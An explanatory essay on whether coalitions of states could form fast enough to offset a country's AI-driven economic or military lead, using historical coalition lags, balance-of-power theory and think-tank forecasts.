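# Could balancing coalitions keep pace with an AI-driven growth gap?

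## What would it mean for a coalition to keep pace?

A balancing coalition is a group of states that combine against a stronger state, with or without a formal treaty. The best-known cases come from Europe, where coalitions stopped the Habsburgs, Louis XIV, Napoleon, and Germany in two world wars from dominating the continent. Some forecasters think that artificial intelligence (AI) could make one economy, most likely the United States or China, grow so much faster than the rest that within a few years the others could no longer catch up. Whether the other states could combine in time depends on how fast states form coalitions and how fast AI could open the gap.

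### Why states balance

Balancing means acting to offset the power of a stronger or threatening state. *Grand strategy* (McCallion 2024), an explainer for Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, describes the two usual kinds. In internal balancing, a state builds up its own economy, technology or armed forces. In external balancing, it allies with other states or tries to keep its rivals from allying with each other. A state's size largely determines which kind it can use. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union balanced mostly internally. The Americans spent heavily on technology, especially nuclear weapons, to offset Soviet numbers in Europe, and neither side could find an ally big enough to shift the balance of power. A middle power (here, an advanced economy other than the United States and China) has far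 fewer resources of its own, so it balances mostly by finding partners.

The standard account of why states balance comes from the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz. No higher authority protects states from one another, so a very powerful state is a danger to the others whatever it intends. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), written when the United States had no rival, Waltz argued that a world with a single dominant power is the least durable arrangement. Dominant powers weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad, and even a restrained one leaves weaker states worried about how it will behave later. He therefore expected a new balance, and his candidates for restoring it were the European Union or a coalition led by Germany, China, Japan and, further off, Russia.

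Waltz also admitted that he could not say when a balance would return. His theory covers the pressures on states but not how governments respond to them, and he was content with a balance that arrives "in the blink of an eye" by historical standards. This admission matters more than his prediction for a comparison of speeds, because a balance that returned after thirty years would confirm the prediction but be useless to a state that needed it within five.

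Stephen Walt, another American political scientist, argues in *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988) that states balance against the most threatening state, which need not be the most powerful. In his account, the threat a state poses depends on its overall power, its nearness, its capacity for attack, and the intentions that others read into its conduct. Walt supports this with case studies of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan, and with comparisons of the resources on each side. Britain, France and Russia entered the First World War with 27.9% of world industrial production, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the United States joined and Russia dropped out, the coalition's share was 51.7%. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union outspent Germany on defence by about 4.5 to 1. These wartime figures are weaker evidence than they seem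 that states balance against threat rather than power, since a coalition can outweigh its target even when that target is the strongest single state in the region. The figures for 1950 are clearer evidence, because Western Europe allied with the United States even though the United States produced about 40% of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5%.

That case suggests that a large economic lead may not be enough to prompt other states to form a coalition. A state's intentions can also stay unclear for a long time. Walt attributes the slow response to Nazi Germany to confusion about Hitler's ultimate aims, and notes that the response was no longer slow once events had made those aims clear. Scholars also disagree about whether balancing is the normal reaction. The historian Paul Schroeder denies that it is the most common one, and states may instead bandwagon, or align with the stronger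 side.

A third tradition, power transition theory, starts from unequal growth. Its founder, A. F. K. Organski, held that over the past 150 years "balances of power are the exception, not the rule". *The War Ledger*, by Organski and Jacek Kugler, traces major wars to the different growth rates of the two strongest nations, the dominant one and its challenger. The danger comes when a challenger that is dissatisfied with the existing order catches up. In this theory, domestic growth shifts power much more than alliances do. If AI put the United States further ahead, the dominant nation would be moving out of the challenger's reach, which is safer in Organski's scheme. A Chinese lead would be the standard example of the danger he described.

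### From faster growth to a decisive lead

Forecasts of a runaway lead usually begin with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines AGI less strictly, as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Such systems need compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run them. A country that lacks these cannot make up the shortage by copying software.

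A growth gap is a sustained difference between the leader's growth rate and that of other economies. The leader is the state or bloc whose economy pulls ahead through AI. Growth gaps are not new. Waltz estimated in 2000 that China could keep growing at 7 to 9% a year, which doubles an economy every eight to ten years, and he saw this as one reason to expect a new great power. AGI scenarios involve far larger gaps, and some involve superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises over time.

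The eventual worry is a decisive strategic advantage, a term Nick Bostrom popularised in 2014 for a lead "sufficient to enable" one actor "to achieve complete world domination". People who expect such a lead mostly have military power in mind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls their view the dominance doctrine. On this view, AI systems at some point do most of the work of AI research. Progress then depends on how good one's AI already is, so even a small lead widens. The leader uses its better AI to develop weapons and defences that no rival can counter, and can finally disarm its opponents with little damage to itself.

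*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers whether a country could also become dominant through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. The argument assumes that growth feeds on itself, so bigger economies grow faster. A country with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share today, could still be outgrown by the other three quarters if they traded as one bloc. Once the leader has more than half, no coalition of the others is larger. Forethought calls the argument speculative, sets aside military intervention by other countries, and doubts that a leader could easily stop its technology from spreading through trade, copying or theft. Half of world output is therefore best treated as a warning line in a simple model.

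CNAS disputes that either route is automatic. To gain wealth or military strength from AGI, a state would still have to apply it to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes that could prove unworkable. Neither side has much evidence. Amadori and colleagues collect other people's predictions, many of them from the heads of AI companies, and CNAS describes its own method as informed speculation.

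### Two clocks

Whether a coalition keeps pace depends on two periods. The first, the formation lag, runs from when other states could first see the threat to when a coalition able to act against it exists. The second runs from when the leader begins to grow faster to when the others can no longer offset its lead.

The two need not start together. Count everything in years from the moment the leader's growth speeds up. Let *s* be the time at which other states could see the threat, *F* the formation lag, and *T* the reading at which the growth clock stops. The coalition is in time if

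*s* + *F* < *T*.

If the warning comes before the growth, *s* is negative. A year of earlier warning therefore helps exactly as much as a year of quicker diplomacy. Diffusion and pooled compute among the other states increase *T*, on the right-hand side, by narrowing the growth gap. If the lead that matters is military, *T* also increases with the conversion lag, which is the time a state needs to turn economic or technical superiority into usable military power.

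The leader's growth and the coalition's formation also affect each other. Very fast growth is hard to hide, so it may prompt other states to start forming a coalition sooner. A leader that sees a coalition forming may hurry.

### Signing, matching and denial

"Keeping pace" can mean at least three things, and much disagreement about whether a coalition could do it comes from mixing them up.

- Signing: the states conclude a treaty or some other open commitment to act together.
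- Matching: the coalition's combined output or forces equal the leader's.
- Denial: the coalition can stop the leader from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, even if it is much the weaker side.

An invented example shows how far apart the answers can lie. A leader has an output of 100. Four neighbours have 150 between them and grow at 3% a year. In year 0 the leader's growth jumps to 20% a year and stays there. The neighbours could see the danger from year 1, sign a treaty in year 4 and have a working joint force in year 6, so the formation lag is five years. Suppose also that this force can hold the leader off as long as the leader's output is less than three times theirs. With steady growth rates, the time the leader needs to reach that point is

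*T* = ln(*R*/*r*) / ln((1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*)),

where *r* is the ratio of the leader's output to the coalition's at the start (100/150, or 0.67), *R* is the ratio at which the coalition can no longer cope (3), *g* is the leader's growth rate and *h* the coalition's. The result is a little under ten years. If the leader grows at 60% instead, it is about three years and five months.

| Meaning | Leader grows 20% a year | Leader grows 60% a year |
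| --- | --- | --- |
| Signing | Yes, in year 4 | Yes, in year 4, seven months after the lead has passed three to one |
| Matching | No: the leader overtakes the four after 2.7 years, before they sign | No: it overtakes them within the first year |
| Denial | Yes, from year 6 until just before year 10 | No: the joint force comes more than two years late |

At 20% growth, it would be fair to say both that the coalition formed and held and that it had lost the race before anyone signed. Denial also fails eventually if the growth gap persists, because the leader will pass any fixed ratio. It gives the coalition about four years to speed up its own growth or reach a settlement.

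Real alliances can also sign commitments without doing much to meet them, and have resources without using them together. According to Waltz, European governments resolved after the Gulf War of 1991 to repair the military weaknesses it had exposed, but the resolve "produced few results". He thought the European Union of 2000 had the population, resources and technology of a great power but lacked "the organizational ability and the collective will to use them". A test that compares only total output will therefore overstate what a coalition can do when its members cannot act together.

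The example's weakest assumption is the ratio of three to one, which has no basis outside the example. Nobody knows the true figure, and the right measure may not be a ratio of output at all. Waltz argued that states reach nuclear parity once each has forces that could survive an attack and strike back, however unequal the numbers, and he thought a few Chinese missiles might be enough to deter Washington. If that still holds, a coalition that includes a nuclear power could fall very far behind in output and still deny the leader a decisive advantage. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect the opposite. The forecasts that Amadori and colleagues quote predict that AI will bring missile defences that make retaliation futile, or cyberattacks that disable the retaliating forces beforehand. The time a coalition has depends heavily on which view is right, probably more than on any plausible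 change in growth rates.

### Who might lead, and who would balance

Only the United States and China are currently serious candidates for the lead, either alone or at the head of a bloc. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley.

A leading United States would face China, which is large enough to balance internally, and possibly its own allies. The allies' choice matters a great deal, because Forethought puts the United States at about 25% of world output and the United States with its allies at more than half. If the allies side with Washington, the leading bloc starts with more than half of world output. If they side with China, the United States has to reach that share through its own growth. In the successful breakaway Forethought thinks most likely, the United States and its allies extend today's export controls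 on AI chips and leave authoritarian countries behind.

The allies have reasons to stay with America. It is far from most of them, and Walt argues that distance and a record of tolerable intentions both make a state less threatening. Waltz thought that overwhelming power drives other states away, but he conceded that a dominant state can suppress balancing among those it protects. He quoted a European diplomat: "We can agree on U.S. leadership, but not on one of our own." That preference could weaken if America used AGI to pressure its partners or withheld it from them.

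If China led, the outline of a coalition against it would already exist. The United States has long-standing treaties with its NATO partners, Japan and South Korea, and the bloc would begin with more output than China. China's neighbours would also worry about how close it is. McCallion, who was not considering AI, judges that China's geography makes expansion difficult and that other East Asian states could do most of the counterbalancing.

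This bloc, however, relies on one guarantor, the United States. Waltz called Cold War NATO a treaty of guarantee, in which one country supplied most of the security for the rest. If the United States fell behind in AI, its partners would hold treaties with a state less able to honour them, and would need new arrangements for compute, research and defence that the existing texts do not contain. CNAS already advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, and to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing it. Both proposals aim at denial, and the United States could attempt either without asking an ally.

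## How long have balancing coalitions taken to form?

The best-known balancing coalitions took 6 to 36 years to become able to act, counting from the first clear sign of danger. Counted from later starting points, which are about as easy to defend, they took 3 to 11 years. A rough figure of 5 to 20 years fits neither range well.

Any estimate of how long balancing coalitions take to form has to come from historical cases. Balance-of-power theories do not specify how soon a coalition should form, as Treistman (2017) points out in *The Preemptive Paradox*, a dissertation on how great powers treat rising ones. It is therefore unclear whether Britain's conduct before the two world wars supports or contradicts those theories.

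The start dates below are the earliest a contemporary could reasonably have picked, so the lags are on the long side. A coalition counts as working once its main members have reached a settlement with one another and have forces they can use together.

| Threat | Start date chosen | First major pact | Working coalition | Years to pact | Years to working coalition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
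| Revolutionary and Napoleonic France | 1792: France offers support to revolutions abroad | 1793: first British-led coalition | 1814: Treaty of Chaumont | 1 | 22 |
| Imperial Germany | 1871: unification | 1894: Franco-Russian alliance | 1907: Britain's entente with Russia, after that of 1904 with France | 23 | 36 |
| Nazi Germany | 1933: Hitler takes office | 1939: British and French guarantees to Poland | 1942: alliance of Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States | 6 | 9 |
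| Soviet Union | 1945: end of the wartime alliance's common enemy | 1949: North Atlantic Treaty | 1951: integrated NATO command | 4 | 6 |
| China | 2010: overtakes Japan as the second-largest economy | 2017: Quad revived; 2021: AUKUS | None that joins all the members | 7 and 11 | Still open |

The Quad is a forum in which the United States, Japan, India and Australia consult on security. Under AUKUS, Britain and the United States help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines, and the three countries share other military technology. Neither commits its members to defend one another.

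Two of the pacts had weaker forerunners, so their coalitions could be dated earlier. France and the Soviet Union signed a treaty of mutual assistance in 1935 but never attached a military convention to it, and five West European states signed the Brussels Treaty in 1948. The coalition of Britain, France and Russia could instead be dated later than 1907, since Britain had still not promised France or Russia that it would fight.

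### The start date decides the lag

Imperial Germany shows how much the first column matters. Losing Alsace and part of Lorraine in 1871 convinced France that the new German state was dangerous, but France had no partner. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, worked to keep it isolated. In 1887 he signed the Reinsurance Treaty with Russia, in which each country promised to stay neutral in most wars the other might fight. His successors let the treaty lapse in 1890, and four years later Russia and France were allies. Britain came to see Germany as a threat after 1898, when a German naval law began the construction of a large battle fleet.

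| Count from | To the Franco-Russian alliance (1894) | To the Anglo-French entente (1904) | To the Anglo-Russian entente (1907) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German unification (1871) | 23 years | 33 years | 36 years |
| Lapse of the Reinsurance Treaty (1890) | 4 years | 14 years | 17 years |
| First naval law (1898) | Already signed | 6 years | 9 years |

All three dates make sense because each marks when Germany began to threaten a different state. Germany threatened France from 1871. It became a likely enemy of Russia only after the treaty had lapsed, and of Britain only once it was building battleships. A coalition that needs all three states can't form until the last of them feels threatened.

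The choice of start date matters less for the race described earlier than it seems to. Moving the German start date from 1871 to 1890 shortens the formation lag *F* by nineteen years but makes the moment of warning, *s*, nineteen years later, so the sum in the inequality *s* + *F* < *T* stays the same. This holds only if *s* and *F* are based on the same definition. A forecast that uses the four-year lag of 1890–94 therefore also has to estimate the time until an event like the lapse of the Reinsurance Treaty, a wait that the 23-year lag already includes.

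Scholars disagree about how quickly other powers balanced against France. Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo count from 1798 and find no real balancing until Napoleon had lost his army in Russia in 1812. In their view, the other powers were strong enough to stop him but bandwagoned or hid, because France offered them rewards and its threats were credible. Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, counts from 1792 and finds balancing almost at once. The French government offered support to foreign revolutionaries in November of that year and moved against the Low Countries, and Britain then assembled a coalition with the Netherlands, Spain, Portugal, Naples, Hesse, Prussia and Austria. The two accounts agree on most of the events but differ on whether a state that leaves a coalition after losing a battle has stopped balancing.

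The lags are much shorter when counted from the latest plausible start dates. They are 11 years from Napoleon's renewed war with Britain in 1803 to Chaumont, 9 from the German naval law to the last entente, 6 from the occupation of the Rhineland in 1936 to the wartime alliance, and only 3 from the communist takeover in Prague in 1948 to the NATO command. The lower end of the five-to-twenty-year range is therefore still roughly right. The upper end depends almost entirely on France, and on how one interprets the 22 years in which coalitions kept forming and collapsing.

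### Where the years went

States that form a coalition have usually recognised the threat, settled their quarrels with each other, bargained over who pays, and built forces that can act together, though seldom in a neat order. The slowest step has differed from case to case, which matters for anyone hoping to speed up the process, with AI or by other means.

States recognized the threat from revolutionary France almost immediately, but they took two decades to produce armies that could beat the French and to keep those armies in the field at the same time. France had learned to conscript and supply mass armies, while its enemies still fought with small professional ones. According to Whiteneck, Prussia did not adapt until nearly the end of the wars. Whiteneck lists ten occasions on which a state left a British-led coalition, and attributes eight to defeat, occupation or the threat of invasion.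 The other two were both in 1800, when Prussia left over a dispute about the division of Poland and Russia left because its tsar, Paul I, was hostile to Britain. Britain was at war with France for 22 years in all, Russia for about 13 and a half, Austria for 13 and Prussia for 8.

Money was a smaller obstacle because Britain could subsidize its allies. It gave them £9.5 million between 1793 and 1802 and £23.25 million in the following decade. Whiteneck argues that British leadership decided what the continental states did, and illustrates this with a simple game in which a state threatened by France ranks its options from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Without active British leadership, joining a coalition ranks 1 and staying out ranks 2, so the state stays out. With British money, ships and troops, joining ranks 4 and staying out ranks 1. Whiteneck chose these rankings to fit the history, so the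 game doesn't test the claim. The dates partly support it. The winning coalition formed after Britain had kept an army on the continent for several years, but also after Napoleon had wrecked his own army in Russia, and the two causes are hard to separate.

The coalition that defeated Napoleon in 1814 reached its fullest agreement only when the fighting was nearly over. Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria allied at Reichenbach in June 1813. At Chaumont, in March 1814, each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and to make no separate peace, and Britain also promised a subsidy of £5 million. Napoleon abdicated a month later.

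In the coalition against imperial Germany, settling quarrels among the partners took the most time. Britain and France had come close to war in 1898 over Fashoda, a fort on the upper Nile, and Britain and Russia had been rivals in Asia for most of the nineteenth century. The entente of 1904 was mainly a colonial bargain, in which France accepted Britain's position in Egypt and Britain accepted French ambitions in Morocco. The 1907 entente between Britain and Russia settled similar disputes over Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet. German power did little to speed up these settlements, partly because none of the disputes was about Germany. Ideology mattered less than one might expect. Davis notes in *Victims of Success?*, a study of alliances written for NATO, that republican France allied with autocratic Russia, and that Britain put aside similar objections to Russian rule in 1813 and again in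 1914.

The coalition against the Soviet Union agreed on a treaty quickly but built its forces slowly. By 1947 Washington and London had largely stopped hoping for cooperation with Moscow, and the North Atlantic Treaty followed within two years. It created no joint army. The Korean War, which began in June 1950, persuaded the members that they needed one, and General Dwight Eisenhower's headquarters took command of the allied forces in Europe in April 1951. At Lisbon in 1952 the members set targets for army divisions that they never met. The largest reserve of manpower was in West Germany, but a dispute among the allies delayed the building of forces there. The United States proposed in September 1950 that West Germans serve in the common defence. France, five years after the end of the German occupation, proposed a European army to contain them, then voted the plan down in 1954. West Germany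 joined NATO in 1955, ten years after the start date in the table.

The states balancing against China have been slow at every stage. The Quad first met in 2007, lapsed when Australia withdrew the following year and returned only in 2017. Much of this delay was in recognizing the threat, or at least in admitting it publicly, since China was a leading trading partner of every member. Building forces will probably take longest. Under the plan that the AUKUS governments published in 2023, the United States is to sell Australia submarines in the early 2030s, and the first one built in Australia is due in the early 2040s, some twenty years after the agreement. The older American alliances with Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines predate the threat, so the lag would be zero if they counted as the coalition. But they cover only part of the task. They bind each ally to the United States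 and not to the others, so Japan is not obliged to help the Philippines.

### Passing the buck

In the 1930s, the main obstacle was bargaining over who would bear the burden of stopping Germany. Political scientists call the typical failure buck-passing, in which a state leaves others to stop a dangerous power. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) gives two motives for it. The state saves money and lives, and it may come out stronger if the other powers exhaust each other. When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead. Some leaders in both countries also hoped that Germany and the Soviet Union would wear each other down.

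Before 1914 the same countries had made the opposite mistake. They tied themselves so closely to their allies that when one state went to war, the rest were drawn in, which Christensen and Snyder call chain-ganging. They attribute both mistakes to what generals and governments believed about war. Before 1914 they thought that the attacker had the advantage and that an ally could collapse within weeks, so waiting seemed too dangerous. Before 1939 they expected long, costly wars that favoured the defender, so they thought an ally could hold out alone for a while and bear the first losses. Both beliefs were wrong. Christensen and Snyder already knew these two cases when they built the theory, so it is best read as a plausible account of those two. If the theory is right, a coalition against an AI leader would form sooner when governments believed that AI favoured the attacker.

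*Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, by Savic and Shirkey, combines formal models with studies of the 1930s and the South China Sea. Its model suggests that governments are more tempted to pass the burden of balancing to the future than to other states. The cost of rearming now is high and certain, whereas the threat may fade and an army built next year may be better. Governments face the same decision every few months and can put it off each time. In Savic and Shirkey's reading, Britain and France waited because they did not know how strong Germany was. Walt's explanation is closer to a misjudgment of Hitler's aims, but Savic and Shirkey hold that most of the British cabinet regarded Germany as a long-term danger and that the French largely understood what they faced.

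Most of the evidence comes from the Munich crisis of September 1938, when Hitler demanded the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. The British counted 89 German divisions against about 60 for France, Britain and Czechoslovakia together. The French estimated that Germany had 116 divisions and 2,760 front-line aircraft, when it actually had 72 divisions and 1,669 aircraft. German generals were warning Hitler that his plan left ten divisions in the west to face 56 French ones. Britain and France each tended to compare only its own forces with Germany's, and Britain would promise France no more than two divisions.

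The other possible partners also stayed out. Poland wanted a piece of Czechoslovakia and mobilised to stop Soviet troops from crossing its territory. The Soviet Union did not offer help unconditionally until 3 October, after the Germans had occupied the Czechoslovak defences.

The British and French governments may also have believed the inflated figures because they wanted a reason not to fight. Daladier, the French prime minister, told the British in April 1938 that politics determined the military situation and not the reverse. Savic and Shirkey leave open how far leaders were looking for an excuse. Their model allows each state only to balance or do nothing, but Britain and France were rearming throughout, at less than full speed. Those years of rearmament shortened the last stage once war came, but by waiting, the coalition lost Czechoslovakia's army, its fortifications and its arms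 industry, which belonged to Germany in 1939.

The United States left the balancing to others for longer than any other country. According to an essay on the balance of power in the online encyclopedia American Foreign Relations, the future allies were disputing how much each should contribute before they had formed an alliance. American sympathies were clear, and economic aid to Britain and France began slowly, but the United States felt so secure that it saw no moment at which it had to act. The essay distinguishes a cause for war from an occasion for war, and Hitler took care not to provide an occasion. Japan provided one by attacking Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and Germany declared war on the United States four days later. The grand alliance of 1942 therefore owed at least as much to the aggressors' actions, including the invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941, as to any country's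 decision to balance.

### Coalitions that formed in months

Some coalitions have formed much faster. Britain and France were already backing the Ottoman Empire in negotiations when it went to war with Russia in October 1853. Russia destroyed a Turkish squadron at Sinope, the British and French fleets entered the Black Sea, and by mid-April 1854 Britain, France and the Ottoman Empire were allies. By Davis's account, the alliance took about six months to form, even though its members shared no ideology and Britain and France had fought each other at Waterloo only 39 years earlier. Austria, which had first tried to avert the war, joined in December 1854 in exchange for a guarantee of its Italian possessions.

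The coalition against Iraq took a little over five months to form and begin its air campaign. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the United Nations Security Council condemned the invasion the same day. American troops began to arrive in Saudi Arabia within a week. The air campaign opened on 17 January 1991, by which time more than thirty countries had joined the coalition.

The coalition against Iraq in 1990 passed through each of the four stages quickly. The threat was clear because Iraq had annexed Kuwait. There were real quarrels among the partners, since Syria and Egypt were joining an American-led war on another Arab state, but the end of the Cold War had removed the worst one, between Washington and Moscow. The Gulf states, Japan and Germany paid most of the roughly $60 billion cost. Joint forces were easier to assemble because the American command responsible for the region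 had rehearsed the defence of Saudi Arabia in July 1990, and the Saudis had already built large modern bases.

Support for Ukraine began even faster. Russia launched its full invasion on 24 February 2022. Within four days, the European Union had agreed to pay for weapons, and the main Western economies had moved to freeze the Russian central bank's reserves. On 26 April, two months after the invasion, defence officials from about forty countries met at the American air base at Ramstein, Germany, and set up a standing group to coordinate arms deliveries. NATO members were used to planning together and had a secure place to do it, and the United States had stocks of weapons.

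These countries did not have to make the hardest commitment, which was to fight, but the later stages were still slow. Western governments did not agree to send their own main battle tanks to Ukraine until January 2023, and the first American-made F-16 fighters arrived in mid-2024. The European Union promised a million artillery shells by March 2024 and delivered little more than half of them on time. Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022 but was not admitted until March 2024, because Turkey and then Hungary held up its entry. The start date matters as much here as it does for Germany. If the count starts with Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, which drew limited sanctions and modest military aid, the coalition took eight years to form.

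In both recent cases, an open attack made governments recognise the threat. Each coalition already had a leader that could organise it and pay for much of it, and members could use existing alliances, bases and forces. A growing economic lead involves no such event. It would appear as a series of growth figures, and governments could explain each one away or wait another quarter before acting.

The other difficulty is that the United States led both coalitions, each against a much smaller economy. If the United States pulled ahead through AI, other states would have to balance against the country that had made those coalitions fast.

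### The coalitions nobody lists

Every case so far is famous, and most became famous because a coalition formed and won. The same selection bias affects *The Coalition* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. To show that enemies can combine against an urgent threat, MIRI lists seven coalitions of former rivals, from the Greek league against Persia in 481 BC to the campaign against the Islamic State group from 2014. The list includes no coalitions that failed to form, and in nearly all seven cases the enemy had already attacked someone.

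A list of rivals that united against a common threat can show that such coalitions sometimes form, but not how often they fail to. The time they take to form also varies widely. The American-led coalition against Islamic State formed about three months after the group captured Mosul in June 2014, while China's Nationalists and Communists did not suspend their civil war until five years after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931.

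The count should also include coalitions that failed. ACOUP's *Collections* (2023), a historian's blog series, describes Greek states balancing in turn against Athens, Sparta and Thebes, and then failing against Macedon in 338 BC. Rome overcame two large coalitions, arguably three, on its way to dominating the Mediterranean. In China, Qin defeated its six main rivals one by one and had absorbed them all by 221 BC. The failed coalitions either formed and lost or never held together long enough to keep pace with the rising power.

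In other cases, established powers hardly tried to balance against a rising state. Treistman finds that Britain and France did nothing to stop the rise of Prussia in the mid-eighteenth century because they were busy balancing each other, and that the United States came to dominate its region without resistance from the existing powers. He argues that established powers worry about rivals who can hurt them now and discount weaker states that might do so later. The same could happen with an AI-driven growth gap, because a state whose economy has just begun to accelerate looks much as it did before. Since no coalition ever formed to stop the United States from dominating its region, that case has no lag to measure, but estimates that leave it out make coalitions look quicker to form than they are.

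There is also a bias the other way, because few books are written about coalitions that form quickly and make their target back down without a great war. In March 1878 Russia imposed a treaty on the defeated Ottoman Empire that would have given Russia a dominant position in the Balkans. Britain moved its fleet close to Constantinople, Austria-Hungary objected, and by July Russia had accepted a much smaller gain at the Congress of Berlin. Few lists of balancing coalitions include this episode. No one has a full register of such cases, so we can only guess how far they offset the missing failures. Statistical studies that cover many states over long periods avoid some of this bias, but they are mostly about whether states balance, not how soon.

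The famous cases also overlap. Britain, France, Russia and Germany appear in three of the five rows, with many of the same quarrels and some of the same memories, so the five cases provide less information than five independent ones would. Measured from the earliest start dates, none of the five had a working coalition within five years and two had one within ten. Measured from the latest start dates, one of the four completed cases had a working coalition within five years and three had one within ten. Including states that nobody opposed would lower these shares, and including quick successes like the one in 1878 would raise them.

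## Do states combine against a leader whose strength is economic?

The lags in the previous section come mostly from cases in which a coalition eventually formed, but often none does. Over the past five centuries, Europe's great powers have regularly combined against a land power that came close to dominating the continent. They have combined much less often against the leading sea power, which was usually also the leading economy, and no coalition of great powers has formed against the United States since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. A country that grew rich through AI would at first look more like a trading power than like Napoleon's France, so other states might never combine against it, even if they could do so quickly.

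Let *p* be the probability that a coalition ever forms, and *q* the probability that it forms in time if it forms at all. The chance of a timely coalition is *pq*, which is never higher than *p*. In an invented example where *p* is 0.3, doubling *q* from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the chance from 12% to 24%, but even if any coalition were certain to form in time, the chance would be only 30%. Nobody has a good estimate of *p* for an AI leader.

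### Five centuries on land and at sea

The main evidence comes from two studies by the American political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson. The first, *Hegemonic Threats and Great-Power Balancing in Europe, 1495–1999* (2005), covers alliances among the European great powers and only partly supports the traditional view. According to their summary in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), the great powers systematically balanced against land powers that approached hegemony, meaning dominance over a whole system of states, but not against weaker leading land powers.

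The second study, Levy and Thompson's *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), covers the global system, where the leader was a naval power. It compares the concentration of power with the frequency and size of great-power alliances with and against the leader. As power at sea became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller. Alliances with the leading sea power were also larger and more frequent than alliances against it. In their view, the absence of a coalition against the United States is therefore not puzzling, because the core claims of balance-of-power theory fit only Europe and perhaps some other continents.

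They explain the difference by what armies and navies can do. Governments care most about their territory and their constitution. A large army can cross a frontier, seize land, depose the leaders and impose a new political system, while a navy can do little of this to another great power. The Netherlands in the seventeenth century, Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth, and the United States today have had less ability and less reason to invade other great powers, and have built fleets mainly to protect and expand trade. Other countries might resent the terms of that trade, but they fear invasion far more. The blog post *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010) reproduces the core of this argument, including the British writer Norman Angell's 1915 explanation that "'marinism' does not encroach on social and political freedom and militarism does".

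States also have reasons to join a sea power. It can help them against a threatening neighbour, and it gives them access to the world's largest market. Some join because they expect it to win a coming war and want a share of the spoils.

The pattern has exceptions. France, Spain and the Dutch Republic fought Britain during the American War of Independence, and in 1780 Russia organised a league of neutral states to resist British searches of their ships. Britain had interfered with the neutral states' trade but had not threatened to invade them, which suggests that a commercial leader can provoke a coalition by using its control over commerce as a weapon.

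The statistical evidence is also limited, because only a handful of states led at sea in the five hundred years the data cover. Each led for decades, during which much else about it stayed the same. The data can show that coalitions against sea powers were rarer, but they are much weaker evidence of which feature of a sea power was responsible.

### Trade or water?

David Blagden, a British scholar of international security, pressed this point in a 2011 exchange with Levy and Thompson in the journal *International Security*. Britain is an island and an ocean separates the United States from the other great powers, so perhaps other states didn't balance against them because water made it hard for them to land an army, whatever their intentions. Similarly, according to Brooks and Wohlforth (2005) in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, the political scientist John Mearsheimer's version of balance-of-power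 theory applies only to great powers that border one another, not to offshore ones such as the United States.

One of the leading sea powers in Levy and Thompson's 2010 article, the Netherlands, had a long land frontier, so its history helps test whether states combine against an economic leader that water doesn't protect. The Dutch record is mixed. In 1672 England, France and two small German states attacked the Dutch Republic together. By the end of 1673, the Habsburg emperor and Spain had joined the Dutch against France. Levy and Thompson would expect the second alliance, in which land powers helped a trading power against the strongest army in Europe. The English attack also fits their view that sea powers threaten each other more than they threaten land powers. But one such leader is too little evidence to settle the question.

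The two explanations lead to different forecasts for AI. If water protected Britain and the United States from coalitions, China would provoke more opposition than the United States with the same economic lead, because China has land borders with India, Russia and Vietnam. If a preference for markets protected them, other states might also tolerate a China that grew by selling things abroad. If water mattered because it kept armies out, it would matter less for a leader that could do damage through computer networks.

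Blagden's second objection is that counting alliances leaves out internal balancing. A state that responds to a leading sea power by building its own fleet, as Germany did from 1898, does not appear in the totals. Levy and Thompson accept that great powers often respond to a dominant land power by arming as well as by allying, but their results for sea powers concern coalitions. Their claim that coalitions seldom form against leading sea powers therefore stands, but states can still resist such powers by arming. This matters most for China, which could respond to an American lead with its own chips, models and weapons, without allies.

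### Outside modern Europe

A leader that looked like a land power would not necessarily face a coalition either. Most of what scholars believe about balancing comes from modern European history, according to *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007). The book tests the theory on eight other cases, which range from Assyria in 900–600 BCE to East Asia in 1300–1900 and include ancient India, Rome and the Americas before 1800. It examines whether states usually balance against a would-be hegemon and whether a balance is the most common state of affairs, and its editors conclude that much of the conventional wisdom does not hold up outside Europe. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) presents the same project in article form and reports no general tendency towards balance. The two publications share their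 cases, so they should count as one body of evidence.

Assyria, Rome and Qin were land powers that fought their way to dominance. Levy and Thompson find that coalitions formed against this kind of state in Europe, but the rivals of these three ultimately failed to stop them. Europe's record may therefore be partly due to conditions specific to Europe, and a forecast that other states will combine against any sufficiently threatening leader relies heavily on evidence from one continent.

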